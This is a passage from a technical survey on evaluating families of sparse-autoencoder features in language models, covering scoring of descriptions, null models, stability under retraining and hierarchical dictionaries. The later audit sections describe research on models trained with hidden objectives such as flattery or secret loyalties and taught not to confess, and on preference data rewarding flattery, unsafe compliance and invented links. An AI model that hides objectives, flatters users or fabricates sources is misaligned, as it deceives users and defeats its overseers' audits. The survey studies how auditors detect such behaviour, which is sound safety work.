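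A low score can come from a weak predictor rather than a bad description. On a sample of 50 features, GPT-4o's labels scored about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's when GPT-3.5-turbo made the predictions. The weaker model apparently limited the scores, so scores from different predictors aren't comparable.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions matched the families' effects on search results. They took a search query, raised or lowered the scores of all the features in one family, and ran the search again. A language model compared the two sets of results and picked from five descriptions the one that matched the change. The model was about as accurate as when they changed a single feature. Lowering a family's scores worked better than rewriting the query in words, but raising them did not. The researchers suggest that lowering every member's score removes a subject thoroughly,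 whereas a search for more of a general subject doesn't need all of its subtopics.

### Random abstracts make the test too easy

The prediction test can give a low score to a narrow summary and a high score to a broad one. Suppose we test the machine-learning family on 40 abstracts that activate it, five for each member, and 40 that don't. "Neural networks for astronomical data" might match only the 20 abstracts for the first four features, which gives a recall of 0.5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. "Computational methods in astronomy" would match all 40. If the other 40 abstracts are random and none is about computation, the broad summary gets a perfect score.

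Now suppose that 20 of the 40 non-activating abstracts come from neighboring families, such as those for simulations and Bayesian statistics. The broad summary wrongly matches all 20, so its precision falls to 0.67 and its F1 to 0.80. A summary with the right scope would still score close to 1. The choice of non-activating texts matters at least as much as their number, and a good score against random texts is weak evidence that a summary is specific enough to distinguish its family from neighboring ones.

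### Writing new texts from the summary

Another way to test a description is to write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the feature. Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each description, then compared how strongly these and 1,000 random texts activated the feature. Their main score is the probability that a new text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, where 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the five descriptions of each neuron averaged 0.65, and the best of the five averaged 0.85.

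SAE features did much worse, averaging 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.43 in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Even the best descriptions reached only 0.57 and 0.54. The formula may be partly responsible, because it counts a tie as a failure, and a feature that fires rarely will often have zero activation on both texts. A family fires more often than any of its members, so this test might suit families better, but Kopf and colleagues applied it only to single features and neurons.

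In a control experiment, shuffling the sentences among the clusters before describing them, or shuffling the finished descriptions, lowered the scores to about chance. A family summary should pass the same check. If it predicts activations no better than another family's summary does, it contains no information specific to that family.

### Does the summary help with a task?

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions help with a practical task, working out how a language model's behavior changed as it learned to play the strategy board game Diplomacy. They ran transcripts of its games through a different model, Gemma 3, and looked for SAE features whose activity changed during training. A language model labeled these features and rated how interesting they were. The researchers discarded those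 that scored below 3 out of 5, then had a language model group the rest by context and behavior. One family, for an imperial Napoleon persona, has four features, including ones for empire and royal titles.

Each description was scored by showing a language model two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came first. The model answered first without the description, then with it in the prompt. Adding the description made a significant difference for 26 of 29 families (90%) but only 9 of 20 single features (45%). The description of the Napoleon family raised accuracy by 47 percentage points.

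The gap between 90% and 45% probably overstates the benefit of grouping. The families contain only features that passed the filter for interest, while the 20 single features were a random sample from a pool of 200, so the filter may account for some of the difference. None of the three single features listed as examples in the results table reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which is puzzling. One excerpt in each pair came from texts on which the feature or family had fired, so the score doesn't measure how often a description would help with excerpts picked at random.

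The family descriptions helped people less consistently than they helped the language model. In a study with 32 participants, 7 of 12 descriptions improved people's accuracy on the same task. A description about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points. Several of the pairs used to test it contained no example of the behavior, so a correct summary can still mislead people when the behavior it describes is rare.

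### Intruders and decoys

A different kind of test checks whether the members of a family belong together. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers at once with one set of features. The researchers grouped 1,536 features of a small story-writing model into 73 clusters by how strongly the features interact at the same neurons. GPT-4o read the labels of up to five members of a cluster, then had to pick another member from five candidates. The other four candidates were random features from other clusters. GPT-4o chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and did slightly better on small clusters.

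*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* showed Phi-4 five of a topic's top 20 words and one intruder, a word from another topic, and asked it to find the intruder. Phi-4 succeeded 54% of the time when the features were merged into 50 topics and 40% of the time with 500, where guessing would give 17%. Its average rating of how well each topic's words fit together, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 77 to 71. Intruder scores for different numbers of families are difficult to compare because, with more topics, an intruder is more likely to come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot.

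Neither of these tests uses a summary, but both are easy to adapt to test one. One could show the judge only the family's name, instead of five members, and ask it to pick the missing member. If it did as well with the name as with the members, the name would capture most of what the members share.

The decoy test compares whole sets of texts. One researcher used k-means to group layer 20 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split these in two until there were 2,048. In each of 500 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash received 20 snippets from one real cluster and a decoy set with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. It picked the real cluster about 97% of the time (chance is 50%). It did nearly as well with the original 64 clusters as with the smaller ones. When the real set came from a single SAE feature, Gemini's accuracy was about 79%.

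Each of these clusters is a set of token positions with similar activation vectors, not a set of features, and each position belongs to exactly one cluster. In a feature family, several members can fire on the same token, and different members can fire in quite different texts. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how coherent feature families are. The comparison with SAE features is also uneven, as the researcher points out. The 20 snippets for each of the 64 clusters were the best of about 161,000 candidates, while those for each SAE feature were the best of only about 39, so the SAE sets included many weak activations.

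The score doesn't measure the quality of names because the judge was never given one. A set can pass because its snippets share a word, and several of the Qwen clusters consist of uses of the preposition "in". The test also covers only the 20 snippets closest to a cluster's center, not the many thousands further out. To score a summary with this setup, one could show the judge the summary and two real sets, one from the family and one from its nearest neighbor, and ask which set the summary describes.

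### Exceptions, inherited mistakes and random groups

A summary can fit most of a family and still leave out the exceptions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler named one group in their map "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". Many of its members fit the name, such as features for keyboard shortcuts, arrows and bullets in menus, and code for web pages. But one member fires on file extensions and the command "compile" as well as on the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Another responds to color words in figure captions and to the hyphen in "dual-flush". Someone searching for words about the body would probably not open a group with this name. People wrote the name, but a language model that had to find a common theme could easily leave out the same exceptions.

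Such exceptions barely change average scores. If a family has 20 members, and the test draws equally from each, a summary that misses one member completely can still have a recall of 95%. Reporting the worst member's recall alongside the average would expose the problem without any extra testing. The summary could then mention the exception, or the researcher could move that feature out of the family.

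When the model reads only the labels, their mistakes carry over into the summary. In the "Markers" group on the same map, most of the labels describe the labeling prompt's double angle brackets as if they were part of the text. A summary written from those labels would almost certainly repeat the mistake, and more confidently, because so many labels seem to agree. Showing the model passages should help, provided they don't use the same brackets. Kopf and colleagues, for example, mark tokens with square brackets. If a feature seemed to respond to angle brackets in one format and square brackets in the other, the error would be easy to recognize.

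Language models can also find a theme where there is none. O'Neill and colleagues traced features from smaller dictionaries to larger ones by matching each feature to the closest direction in the smaller dictionary. This grouped three features from the largest astronomy dictionary: Luminous Blue Variables (LBVs), a type of star; Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models, a type of cosmological model; and Lyman Break Galaxies (LBGs), a type of galaxy. Their directions are very different, and the researchers suspect that only the similar abbreviations connect them. A name such as "Stars, galaxies and cosmology" would sound reasonable but would miss that connection.

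Some of the families they built from joint firing were no better. They describe the low-scoring ones as mostly spurious and say short descriptions can't make sense of them. Scoring catches a bad group only if the group scores badly, which is less certain when the test texts are easy to tell apart. A simple precaution is to mix in random groups of the same size, use the same prompt for all groups and allow the answer "no common theme". If the model gives the random groups confident names nearly as often as the candidate families, a confident name is little evidence that a family is real.

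## Testing whether a family is more than an artifact

Even a well-named family could result from chance, the clustering algorithm, a single SAE training run or the text alone. Researchers test each possibility by varying that factor alone and checking whether the family still appears.

| Possible problem | What to do | What a real family should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Cluster randomized data in the same way | Be tighter than the families found there |
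| Clustering algorithm | Change the seed and settings | Keep most of its members |
| Text alone | Train an SAE on a model with shuffled weights | Be missing or much weaker there |
| SAE training run | Retrain from a new random start | Reappear, perhaps with different members |
| Similarity measure | Score the family by a second measure | Beat random groups of similar features |
| No role in the model | Switch the members off together | Affect the output more than such random groups do |

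### Choosing a null model

A null model should keep every property of the data except the relation in question. For joint firing, one option is to shift each feature's firing record along the text by a different random amount. Each feature then fires as often as before and in the same bursts, but its firing no longer lines up with that of the others. Running the same clustering algorithm on the shifted records shows how many families appear by chance and how tight those families are.

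The right null model depends on the claim. Suppose 10% of text blocks are code, and two features each fire in 30% of the code blocks and nowhere else. If they fire independently within code, both fire in 0.9% of all blocks. Their overall rates would predict only 0.09%, and their phi is about 0.28. A null model that slides the firing records across the whole corpus would make the features look strongly related, while one that shuffles only among code blocks would show that they share nothing beyond code. If a family has a more specific name than "code", its features should fire together more often than the within-code shuffle predicts. Null models like those in the lobe study can support only a very broad claim.

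For decoder directions, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the dictionary are a stronger baseline than vectors spread evenly through the space, because real directions may lean toward a common axis and the matched vectors keep that lean. A researcher who presents the best five of 500 clusters should also compare them with the best five from the randomized data, not with average ones.

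### Structure that comes from the text alone

Features can also form groups because of patterns in the text, even if the model has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which preserved the distribution of the weights but destroyed their learned arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

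Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

This control supports the finer features more than the broad families. If a scrambled model still has features that fire only on code, clustering by joint firing could probably find a "code" family in it, because those features fire in the same documents whatever the model has learned. A family that separates kinds of base64 string would be harder to explain this way. Clustering both dictionaries with the same settings and comparing the results would test this.

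Labels can't replace this control. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that automatic labels could still predict well where the features fired. But when they retrained the SAEs, a large share of the trained GPT-2's features reappeared in nearly every run, while the share was far smaller for the random one.

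Evidence from the model's output is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the SAE. SAE training uses activations from one point in the model and no information about what later parts do with them. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that if a feature's effects on the output make sense, this must be a property of the model. The same reasoning should apply to a family's effects.

### Rerunning the clustering

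The cheapest test is to cluster the same dictionary again with another random seed, a different number of clusters or, for joint firing, another half of the text. Each family A then gets a score for its best match among the new families B:

J(A) = max over B of |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a family of ten keeps eight members and gains two new ones, its Jaccard similarity J is 8/12, or 0.67. Changing the number of clusters can lower J even when a family's members stay together. For example, if the eleven San Francisco features all end up in a 40-member California family, J is only 0.28. It therefore helps to also report |A ∩ B| / |A|, the fraction of the original family that stays together, which is 1 in this case.

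HDBSCAN is deterministic, so changing the seed tests nothing unless an earlier step, such as UMAP, is random. One can instead remove a random tenth of the features, cluster again, and check whether the family reappears. Passing this test is necessary but doesn't prove much, because the algorithm can find the same groups every time in a dictionary that would look quite different if retrained.

### Retraining the dictionary

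Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights. They trained two SAEs that differed only in those weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

The Hungarian algorithm paired features from the two dictionaries one to one so that their total similarity was as high as possible. It ran once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

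Only 42% of the features were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When the researchers trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and those with more features active at once shared fewer features. Longer training raised the overlap, and SAEs with the classic sparsity penalty shared more than TopK SAEs.

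Many of the features that did not recur were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fires, but its cosine similarity with the matched feature in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

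Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a matching feature, meaning one with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and around 10% recurred in at most 5%. These figures are higher than those for Pythia, perhaps partly because the test ignored the encoder. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features still almost never recurred after ten billion tokens.

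Retraining a large SAE takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which features will recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with six statistics from a single run. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen recurring feature ranked above a randomly chosen non-recurring one about 87% of the time. A predictor fitted to one run's dictionary worked almost as well on another's.

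The runs have to start independently, which is easy to get wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may partly explain why features match across those SAEs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found a similar problem with archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from data points and had seemed unusually stable. The runs being compared had started from identical dictionaries, so their final agreement didn't show that training had made them similar.

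Near-duplicate features can also inflate the measured match between dictionaries. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that the average match between two dictionaries for the image model CLIP fell from 0.85 to 0.78 after they removed near-duplicates. This test used a version of their method without its safeguard against duplicates.

### Do families recur better than their members?

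Features that tile a circle have no natural positions on it, so two training runs can produce groups that span the same plane even though none of their features match closely.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace the SAEs learned for those 20 was still more similar across runs than expected by chance.

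GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The features that almost never recurred were concentrated in a subspace with an effective size of some 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), compared with about 80% for the features that nearly always did. The main directions of this subspace in one run described the non-recurring features of another run nearly as well as that run's own directions did. This suggests that the features' instability isn't pure noise, but it doesn't show that any particular family recurs, because the subspace is large and covers all the unstable features together.

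Choi and colleagues ran the most direct test of clusters. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the SAE's encoder with a search for the best sparse scores for each input. They trained several dictionaries on CLIP, grouped each one's decoder directions with k-means and matched the cluster centers across runs. On their scale, 1 means that two runs agree as well as two k-means runs on the same dictionary. ConSDL's agreement was 1 with 192 features per cluster, 0.96 with 48, 0.94 with 12 and 0.88 with 3.

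Larger groups recurred better, but some of this is due to averaging. The center of 192 directions changes little when individual members move, so two centers can match even if the clusters contain different features. Ordinary SAEs scored lower than ConSDL, and the gap was widest for small clusters, which people would most want to browse. These results are for an image model, and language models may behave differently.

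Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found contrary evidence in a model that predicts protein structures. They studied five features that did not recur well, four for zinc-binding sites and one for a short sequence motif. For each feature, they took up to eight of the features whose firing correlated most with it in each of several retrained dictionaries, then compared the subspaces these groups spanned.

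The overlap averaged 0.13, where 1 would mean identical subspaces. Groups around features for single amino acids scored 0.36, and groups around features that had failed an interpretability test scored no lower than those around the five. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of this model's 384 dimensions would overlap by about 8/384, or 0.02, so 0.13 is above chance. But it gives no sign that the group recurs when the feature doesn't, at least for groups chosen this way, and five features are a very small sample.

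The same study shows why failing to recur shouldn't rule a feature out. The motif feature has no close match in other dictionaries, but it clearly tracks something real in the proteins. It detected 9 of the 23 occurrences of its motif in the data, and in proteins containing the motif it fired nowhere else. Recurrence is still fairly good evidence for a feature. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionaries recovered the true directions.

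No published study seems to have tested whether individual families of language-model features reappear more reliably than their members when a dictionary is retrained. It would not be hard to cluster the features in each of two independently trained dictionaries, run both dictionaries on fresh text, and record the tokens on which any member of each family fires. Each family's score would be the correlation between its record and that of its best match in the other dictionary. Single features would be scored the same way.

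Random groups of the same size would need the test too, because large groups match more easily. For example, if a family counts as recurring when any member recurs, and 42% of features recur independently of one another, a random group of ten has a 99.6% chance of passing.

### Small changes in wording

Sets of active features can also change from one sentence to the next. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by adding adjectives to a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should mostly stay active in "This is a yellow shovel", along with some new ones for the color. If F₀ is the set of features active on the plain noun and Fₖ the set after k adjectives, the share lost is

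R = |F₀ \ Fₖ| / |F₀|,

where F₀ \ Fₖ means the features in F₀ that are missing from Fₖ.

Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the loss was typically between 20% and 60%, and it grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A TopK SAE has to lose some features when new ones become active, because the number of active features is fixed, but other SAE designs lost features too.

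In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing. Around 80% of these had a score near zero on the noun, just too low to fire. A small change in the activation can therefore be enough to turn a feature off.

This is a problem for anyone who expects every member of a family to be present. Families might be more stable than the exact sets of features if a closely related feature usually replaces one that is lost. For instance, a feature for a particular kind of shovel might replace a general "shovel" feature. Feature absorption would produce such replacements, but the researchers doubt that it explains most of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar trends.

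They did not group the features into families, so they couldn't check for such replacements. One could check by calculating R twice, once for features and once for families, counting a family as active if any member fires. As with retraining, a comparison with random groups of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from size alone.

### Agreement between two measures

A family found with one similarity measure should usually also stand out on another. If the family was grouped by joint firing, one can compare the average decoder cosine among its members with that of random groups of the same size and firing rates. The second measure should be as independent of the first as possible. Label similarity, for instance, is a weak check on joint firing because features that fire in the same documents get their labels from similar texts.

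Joint firing alone isn't enough to show that one feature is the parent of another. *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) shows that requiring a child to fire only when its parent does often links features with unrelated meanings. For example, a feature for one Python command might fire only where a feature for indented text also fires, even though indentation isn't a broader version of the command.

A family that fails the second measure may still be real. If it is based on a curved shape, such as the weekday cycle, it should be tested for that shape instead.

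Effects on the output can serve as a second measure, but comparing the effects on all possible next tokens is noisy, as with the two PLOS ONE features. Bricken and colleagues therefore counted only the token that really came next. At each position t, they multiplied the feature's activation by its effect on that token:

aᵢ(t) = fᵢ(t) · vᵢ(next token)

Here vᵢ lists the feature's effect on each token's score. Two features count as similar if these products rise and fall together across the text. On this measure, features that had similar activations also tended to help predict the same tokens. The measure was used to compare two models, but the same calculation works for members of a family within one dictionary.

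### Switching off a whole family

To test whether the model uses a family, one can set all its members to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Let Δ(S) be the increase in the model's prediction error when the features in S are off. Comparing the whole family with its members gives

interaction(S) = Δ(S) − Σ Δ({i}),

where the sum runs over the features i in S. Suppose switching off either of two similar features raises the error by 0.01, but switching off both raises it by 0.05. The interaction is then 0.03, which suggests that each feature can partly stand in for the other.

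Weekday features would probably show almost no interaction, because they seldom fire on the same token. A better test for them is to switch off the whole family and check whether the predictions that get worse are mainly those that depend on the day of the week.

The size of the effect from switching off a group of features means little without a control. Gerasimov and colleagues needed one when they compared features that recur across runs with features that don't. The recurring features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the others on 0.18%, so they switched off four times as many of the non-recurring features. They repeated this with ten random draws for each group size. Switching off the non-recurring features still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

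This experiment used random sets, and a test of families needs a similar design. The control groups should match the family in size, firing rate and typical activation, and ideally come from the same broad topic. Otherwise a family of code features may look important only because the test text contains a lot of code.

Amplifying a tight family can also affect the model more than amplifying unrelated features because its decoder directions add up to a longer vector, whatever the features mean. Suppose we add ten decoder directions of length 1 to the model's activation. If they are all at right angles, their sum has length √10, or about 3.2. If every pair has a cosine of 0.7, the sum has length √(10 + 90 × 0.7), or about 8.5, which is 2.7 times as long. Scaling both sums to the same length before adding them to the activation removes this advantage.

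The weekday circle probably comes closest to passing these tests, since moving an activation around it changed which day the model predicted. Researchers have run at most one or two of the tests on most published families.

### Trees and overlapping graphs

A family that passes may still have the wrong shape. Feature splitting suggests a tree, but features can also merge. Bricken and colleagues examined this for mathematics and physics features in dictionaries of different sizes. For each pair of features, they calculated the cosine between the activations twice, once over the tokens where the first feature fired and once over the tokens where the second fired, and kept the larger value. A pair therefore scores high when a narrow feature fires on tokens where a broad one also fires, even if the broad one fires mostly on other tokens.

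They linked pairs that scored above about 0.4. A feature in a larger dictionary could be linked to several features in a smaller one, so the links need not form a tree.

We should expect this whenever a feature combines two things. One of their dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. A feature for "the" in physics text is related both to other "the" features and to other physics features. If ten common words each had a separate feature for each of ten subjects, the hundred features would form a grid. A tree could group them first by word or first by subject, but if it grouped them by word, a reader would have to visit ten branches to find all the physics features.

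### Dictionaries trained with families built in

Researchers can also build parents and children into the SAE, much as the block designs for curved shapes build in groups of directions. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to each feature of an ordinary one. The features of the main SAE are the parents, and those of the small SAEs are their children. The reconstruction is

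x̂ = Σ [zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)],

where the sum runs over the active parents j. The first term is the parent's own contribution. In the second, Vⱼ projects the activation into a space with few dimensions, the small SAE picks one child, and Uⱼ converts the result back. A child can fire only if its parent does. An extra term in the training objective rewards the parents for reconstructing the activation alone, so that they don't just become switches for their children.

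This design avoids the problem that Dorrell found with the classic objective, because the architecture keeps a "dog" parent active alongside its "labrador" child.

One hierarchical SAE gives each parent feature its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child features. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE, and its features were at least as interpretable. It also adds little computation, because only the small SAEs of active parents run. One parent for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The family also fires on a "proposed" tie-up with the software company Oracle and on a place called Bridal Falls, so it partly responds to wording rather than meaning.

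The design assumes that every child has one parent, that only one child of each parent is present at a time, and that all parents have the same number of possible children. These assumptions fit dog breeds fairly well but fit "the" in physics less well, and San Francisco may need far more children than the average topic.

Cao also learns parents and children during training but adds a reconstruction condition to the rule about joint firing. The condition is meant to ensure that the two features are related in what they represent as well as when they fire. The resulting Tree SAE found parent-child pairs much better than earlier SAEs and stayed competitive on several standard benchmarks, but it still assigns each child to a single parent.

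Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, drop that restriction. Their Adaptive Graph SAE considers whole sets of parents for each child, including the empty set. To be accepted, a set must pass three checks:

- All the parents must usually be active when the child is.
- Their combined contribution must resemble the child's.
- The child must improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve without it.

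The middle check uses the score

1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²,

where c is the child, the sum runs over its proposed parents p, and E is an average over inputs that activate the child. Suppose "the in mathematics" contributes 0.6t + 0.6m + 0.53r, where t stands for the word, m for the subject and r for something specific to the combination, all at right angles. If the parents contribute 0.6t and 0.6m, the score is 0.72 for both together and 0.36 for either alone, so the pair wins. The part along r is what lets the child pass the last check. A child made only of t and m would count as redundant.

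The method then uses the graph to adjust the dictionary. It moves content that belongs to the parents out of the child and adds new features where reconstruction errors persist. It then recomputes all the parent sets and repeats these steps until the dictionary and the graph stop changing. In a toy model, the method recovered every true set of parents. On real activations, its links were more reliable and made more sense than those from tree-shaped SAEs or from graphs built after training. Adding or removing its features also changed the model's behavior more effectively than adding or removing ordinary SAE features.

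The comparison with graphs built after training is especially useful, because reconstructing better than an ordinary SAE doesn't show that built-in families are better than clustered ones. The approach still assumes that a child looks roughly like the sum of its parents and that the parents fire with it. If a narrow feature has completely absorbed its parent's role, the parent doesn't fire when the child does, so the check on joint activity could reject the link that needs repair.

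Building families into the dictionary also makes the other tests more important. A dictionary with a slot for 16 children under every parent will have families for any model, even one with shuffled weights. In the Adaptive Graph SAE, the graph shapes the features and the features determine the graph, so agreement between them partly results from training. Independent evidence has to come from retraining, controls or effects on the model's output.

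A related design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested portions of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes broad features into the smallest portion and finer ones into the rest. Its features were the least consistent across retraining when Choi and colleagues compared seven kinds of dictionary on two image models and two language models. The average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.53 for Matryoshka SAEs, 0.73 for TopK SAEs and 0.84 for ConSDL.

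## Families compared with feature lists in auditing and browsing

A real family may or may not save work, depending on whether someone is using the dictionary for auditing or browsing. An auditor looks for an unwanted behavior in a model, or for its cause in the model or its training data. A single feature can settle an audit, so the auditor can skip nearly everything else. Someone who is browsing has no particular suspicion and wants to learn what the dictionary contains, so they need a fair picture of all of it.

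### Lists, search and maps

The simplest tool is a list of features ranked by a relevant score. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built such lists for a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Their tool, SAEfarer, counts how the model classified the articles on which each feature fires. A user can ask which of the 6,144 features go with a specific mistake, such as labeling a science story "Business". But ranking by percentage favors rare features. A feature that fires on three articles, all misclassified, scores 100% and outranks one with 400 mistakes in 500 articles. SAEfarer shows how often each feature fires next to its error rate, which helps users spot such cases.

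Search by text, which matches a phrase against the labels, suits a user who already knows what to look for. The data-analysis toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also ranks documents by how strongly the matching features fire on them. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary text embedding returned a document about loops, while the SAE features returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. Because the toolkit combines several matching features, each search forms a temporary family without clustering the dictionary first.

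Family maps suit a user who has no query. *ConceptViz* (2025) combines a map with a search box. It groups the 16,384 features of an SAE by their labels into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, so even with 90 clusters, each holds about 180 features on average. In one demonstration, a user searched for "superhero" and found a feature for superhero names. A nearby feature on the map fired on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong (the Monkey King). The contrast helped the user see what each feature covered, although a list of nearest neighbors might have done the same.

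Families and feature lists also work well together. In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues published a browser that draws each family as a graph and lists its members in a table with their individual accuracy scores, so a reader can spot a badly labeled member while viewing the family.

### Audits with single features

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective that the organizers had secretly trained into a model. One team found it using individual SAE features, so an audit can succeed without families. We can't tell from one game whether families would have made the audit faster.

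*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams and tested 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training discourages it from confessing. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

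With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text, and the agent read the results. The SAE tool, which listed the most active features at each token, gave little benefit on any type of model.

Feature lists did poorly here, but that doesn't show that families would do better. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why a tool with good evidence could still fail to help: agents didn't use it enough, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Families might help agents with the noise, but can't make them use the tool.

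The SAE tool did use a form of grouping. A language model judged whether the features active at each token shared a theme, and the tool dropped the tokens where they didn't. That probably removed a lot of noise, but it could also have removed a revealing feature that fired among unrelated ones.

Feature lists did better in an audit of training data. The toolkit's developers took 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, a chat model, and looked for features in the prompts that occurred with particular features in the answers. Features for math, lists and LaTeX in the prompts occurred with features for "hope" in the answers, because answers to math problems included the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, and also used it when answering some coding questions, especially ones with several parts and a named character. A language model given the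 same data missed the pattern.

To find such surprises in general, the toolkit drops pairs of features with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because a correlation between them is expected. An auditor looking for odd correlations wants links between families, and links within a family make those harder to find.

When the toolkit compares the outputs of different models, it groups features only after ranking them. It picks the 200 features whose frequencies differ most, writes new labels for them, and has a language model condense the list into at most ten hypotheses. It then measures how often each hypothesis holds. One result was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The process used one-eighth to one-half as many tokens as methods that rely on language models alone. I think ranking before grouping is better for audits, because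 a strong feature reaches the summary whether or not it has related features.

### The audit of the Dolci preference data

The most ambitious use of families so far is in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, where Bhalla and colleagues audited Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 prompts, to predict what a model would learn from it before training. Each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, and training on these pairs teaches a model to write more like the preferred ones.

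They used the 814 clusters of features that fire together. For each pair of answers, each feature in a cluster is assigned +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score u is the average of these values. If a cluster has 20 features, of which six have a value of +1 and one has −1, then u = 5/20 = 0.25.

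A cluster could score above zero everywhere just because preferred answers tend to be longer. The researchers therefore sorted the answer pairs into 512 topic groups and calculated

Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it).

A large positive Δ means that the cluster's features are more strongly associated with preferred answers in this topic group than elsewhere. The topic groups depend on which clusters are active in either answer, regardless of which answer people preferred. Grouping by preference would build the difference being tested into the groups.

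To judge each Δ, they divided it by its standard error, as in Welch's t-test. They also calculated it separately on two halves of the data and kept only results with the same sign in both. That check is weak by itself because noise passes it half the time. With 814 clusters and 512 topic groups, there are about 417,000 combinations, so about 200,000 could pass by chance. Most of the protection against chance results comes from ranking each result by its smaller effect across the two halves, which puts large, repeatable differences at the top.

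The audit found that some of Dolci's preferred answers comply with unsafe requests. The trained model did become less robust on standard tests with harmful prompts. A second analysis, which started from clusters of prompt features, found narrower problems. The data rewarded flattering agreement with users' physics speculations, questionable fan fiction, knowledge of which benchmark a question came from, and, on sensitive topics, links that were almost always invented. Many of these clusters each cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 examples.

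Across clusters, the shift predicted from the data explained 90% of the variance in how the model's answers changed. The figure was 58% for the analysis that started from prompts.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop the model from learning the unwanted behaviors. They removed examples or tokens from the data, subtracted a penalty from the training reward, steered the model's activations during training, or added a prompt asking for the behavior so that the model needn't learn it as a general habit. For excessive formatting, removing tokens and adjusting the reward worked best. For safety, adjusting the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The four narrow behaviors became less common on average, but the change was statistically significant only for the invented links.

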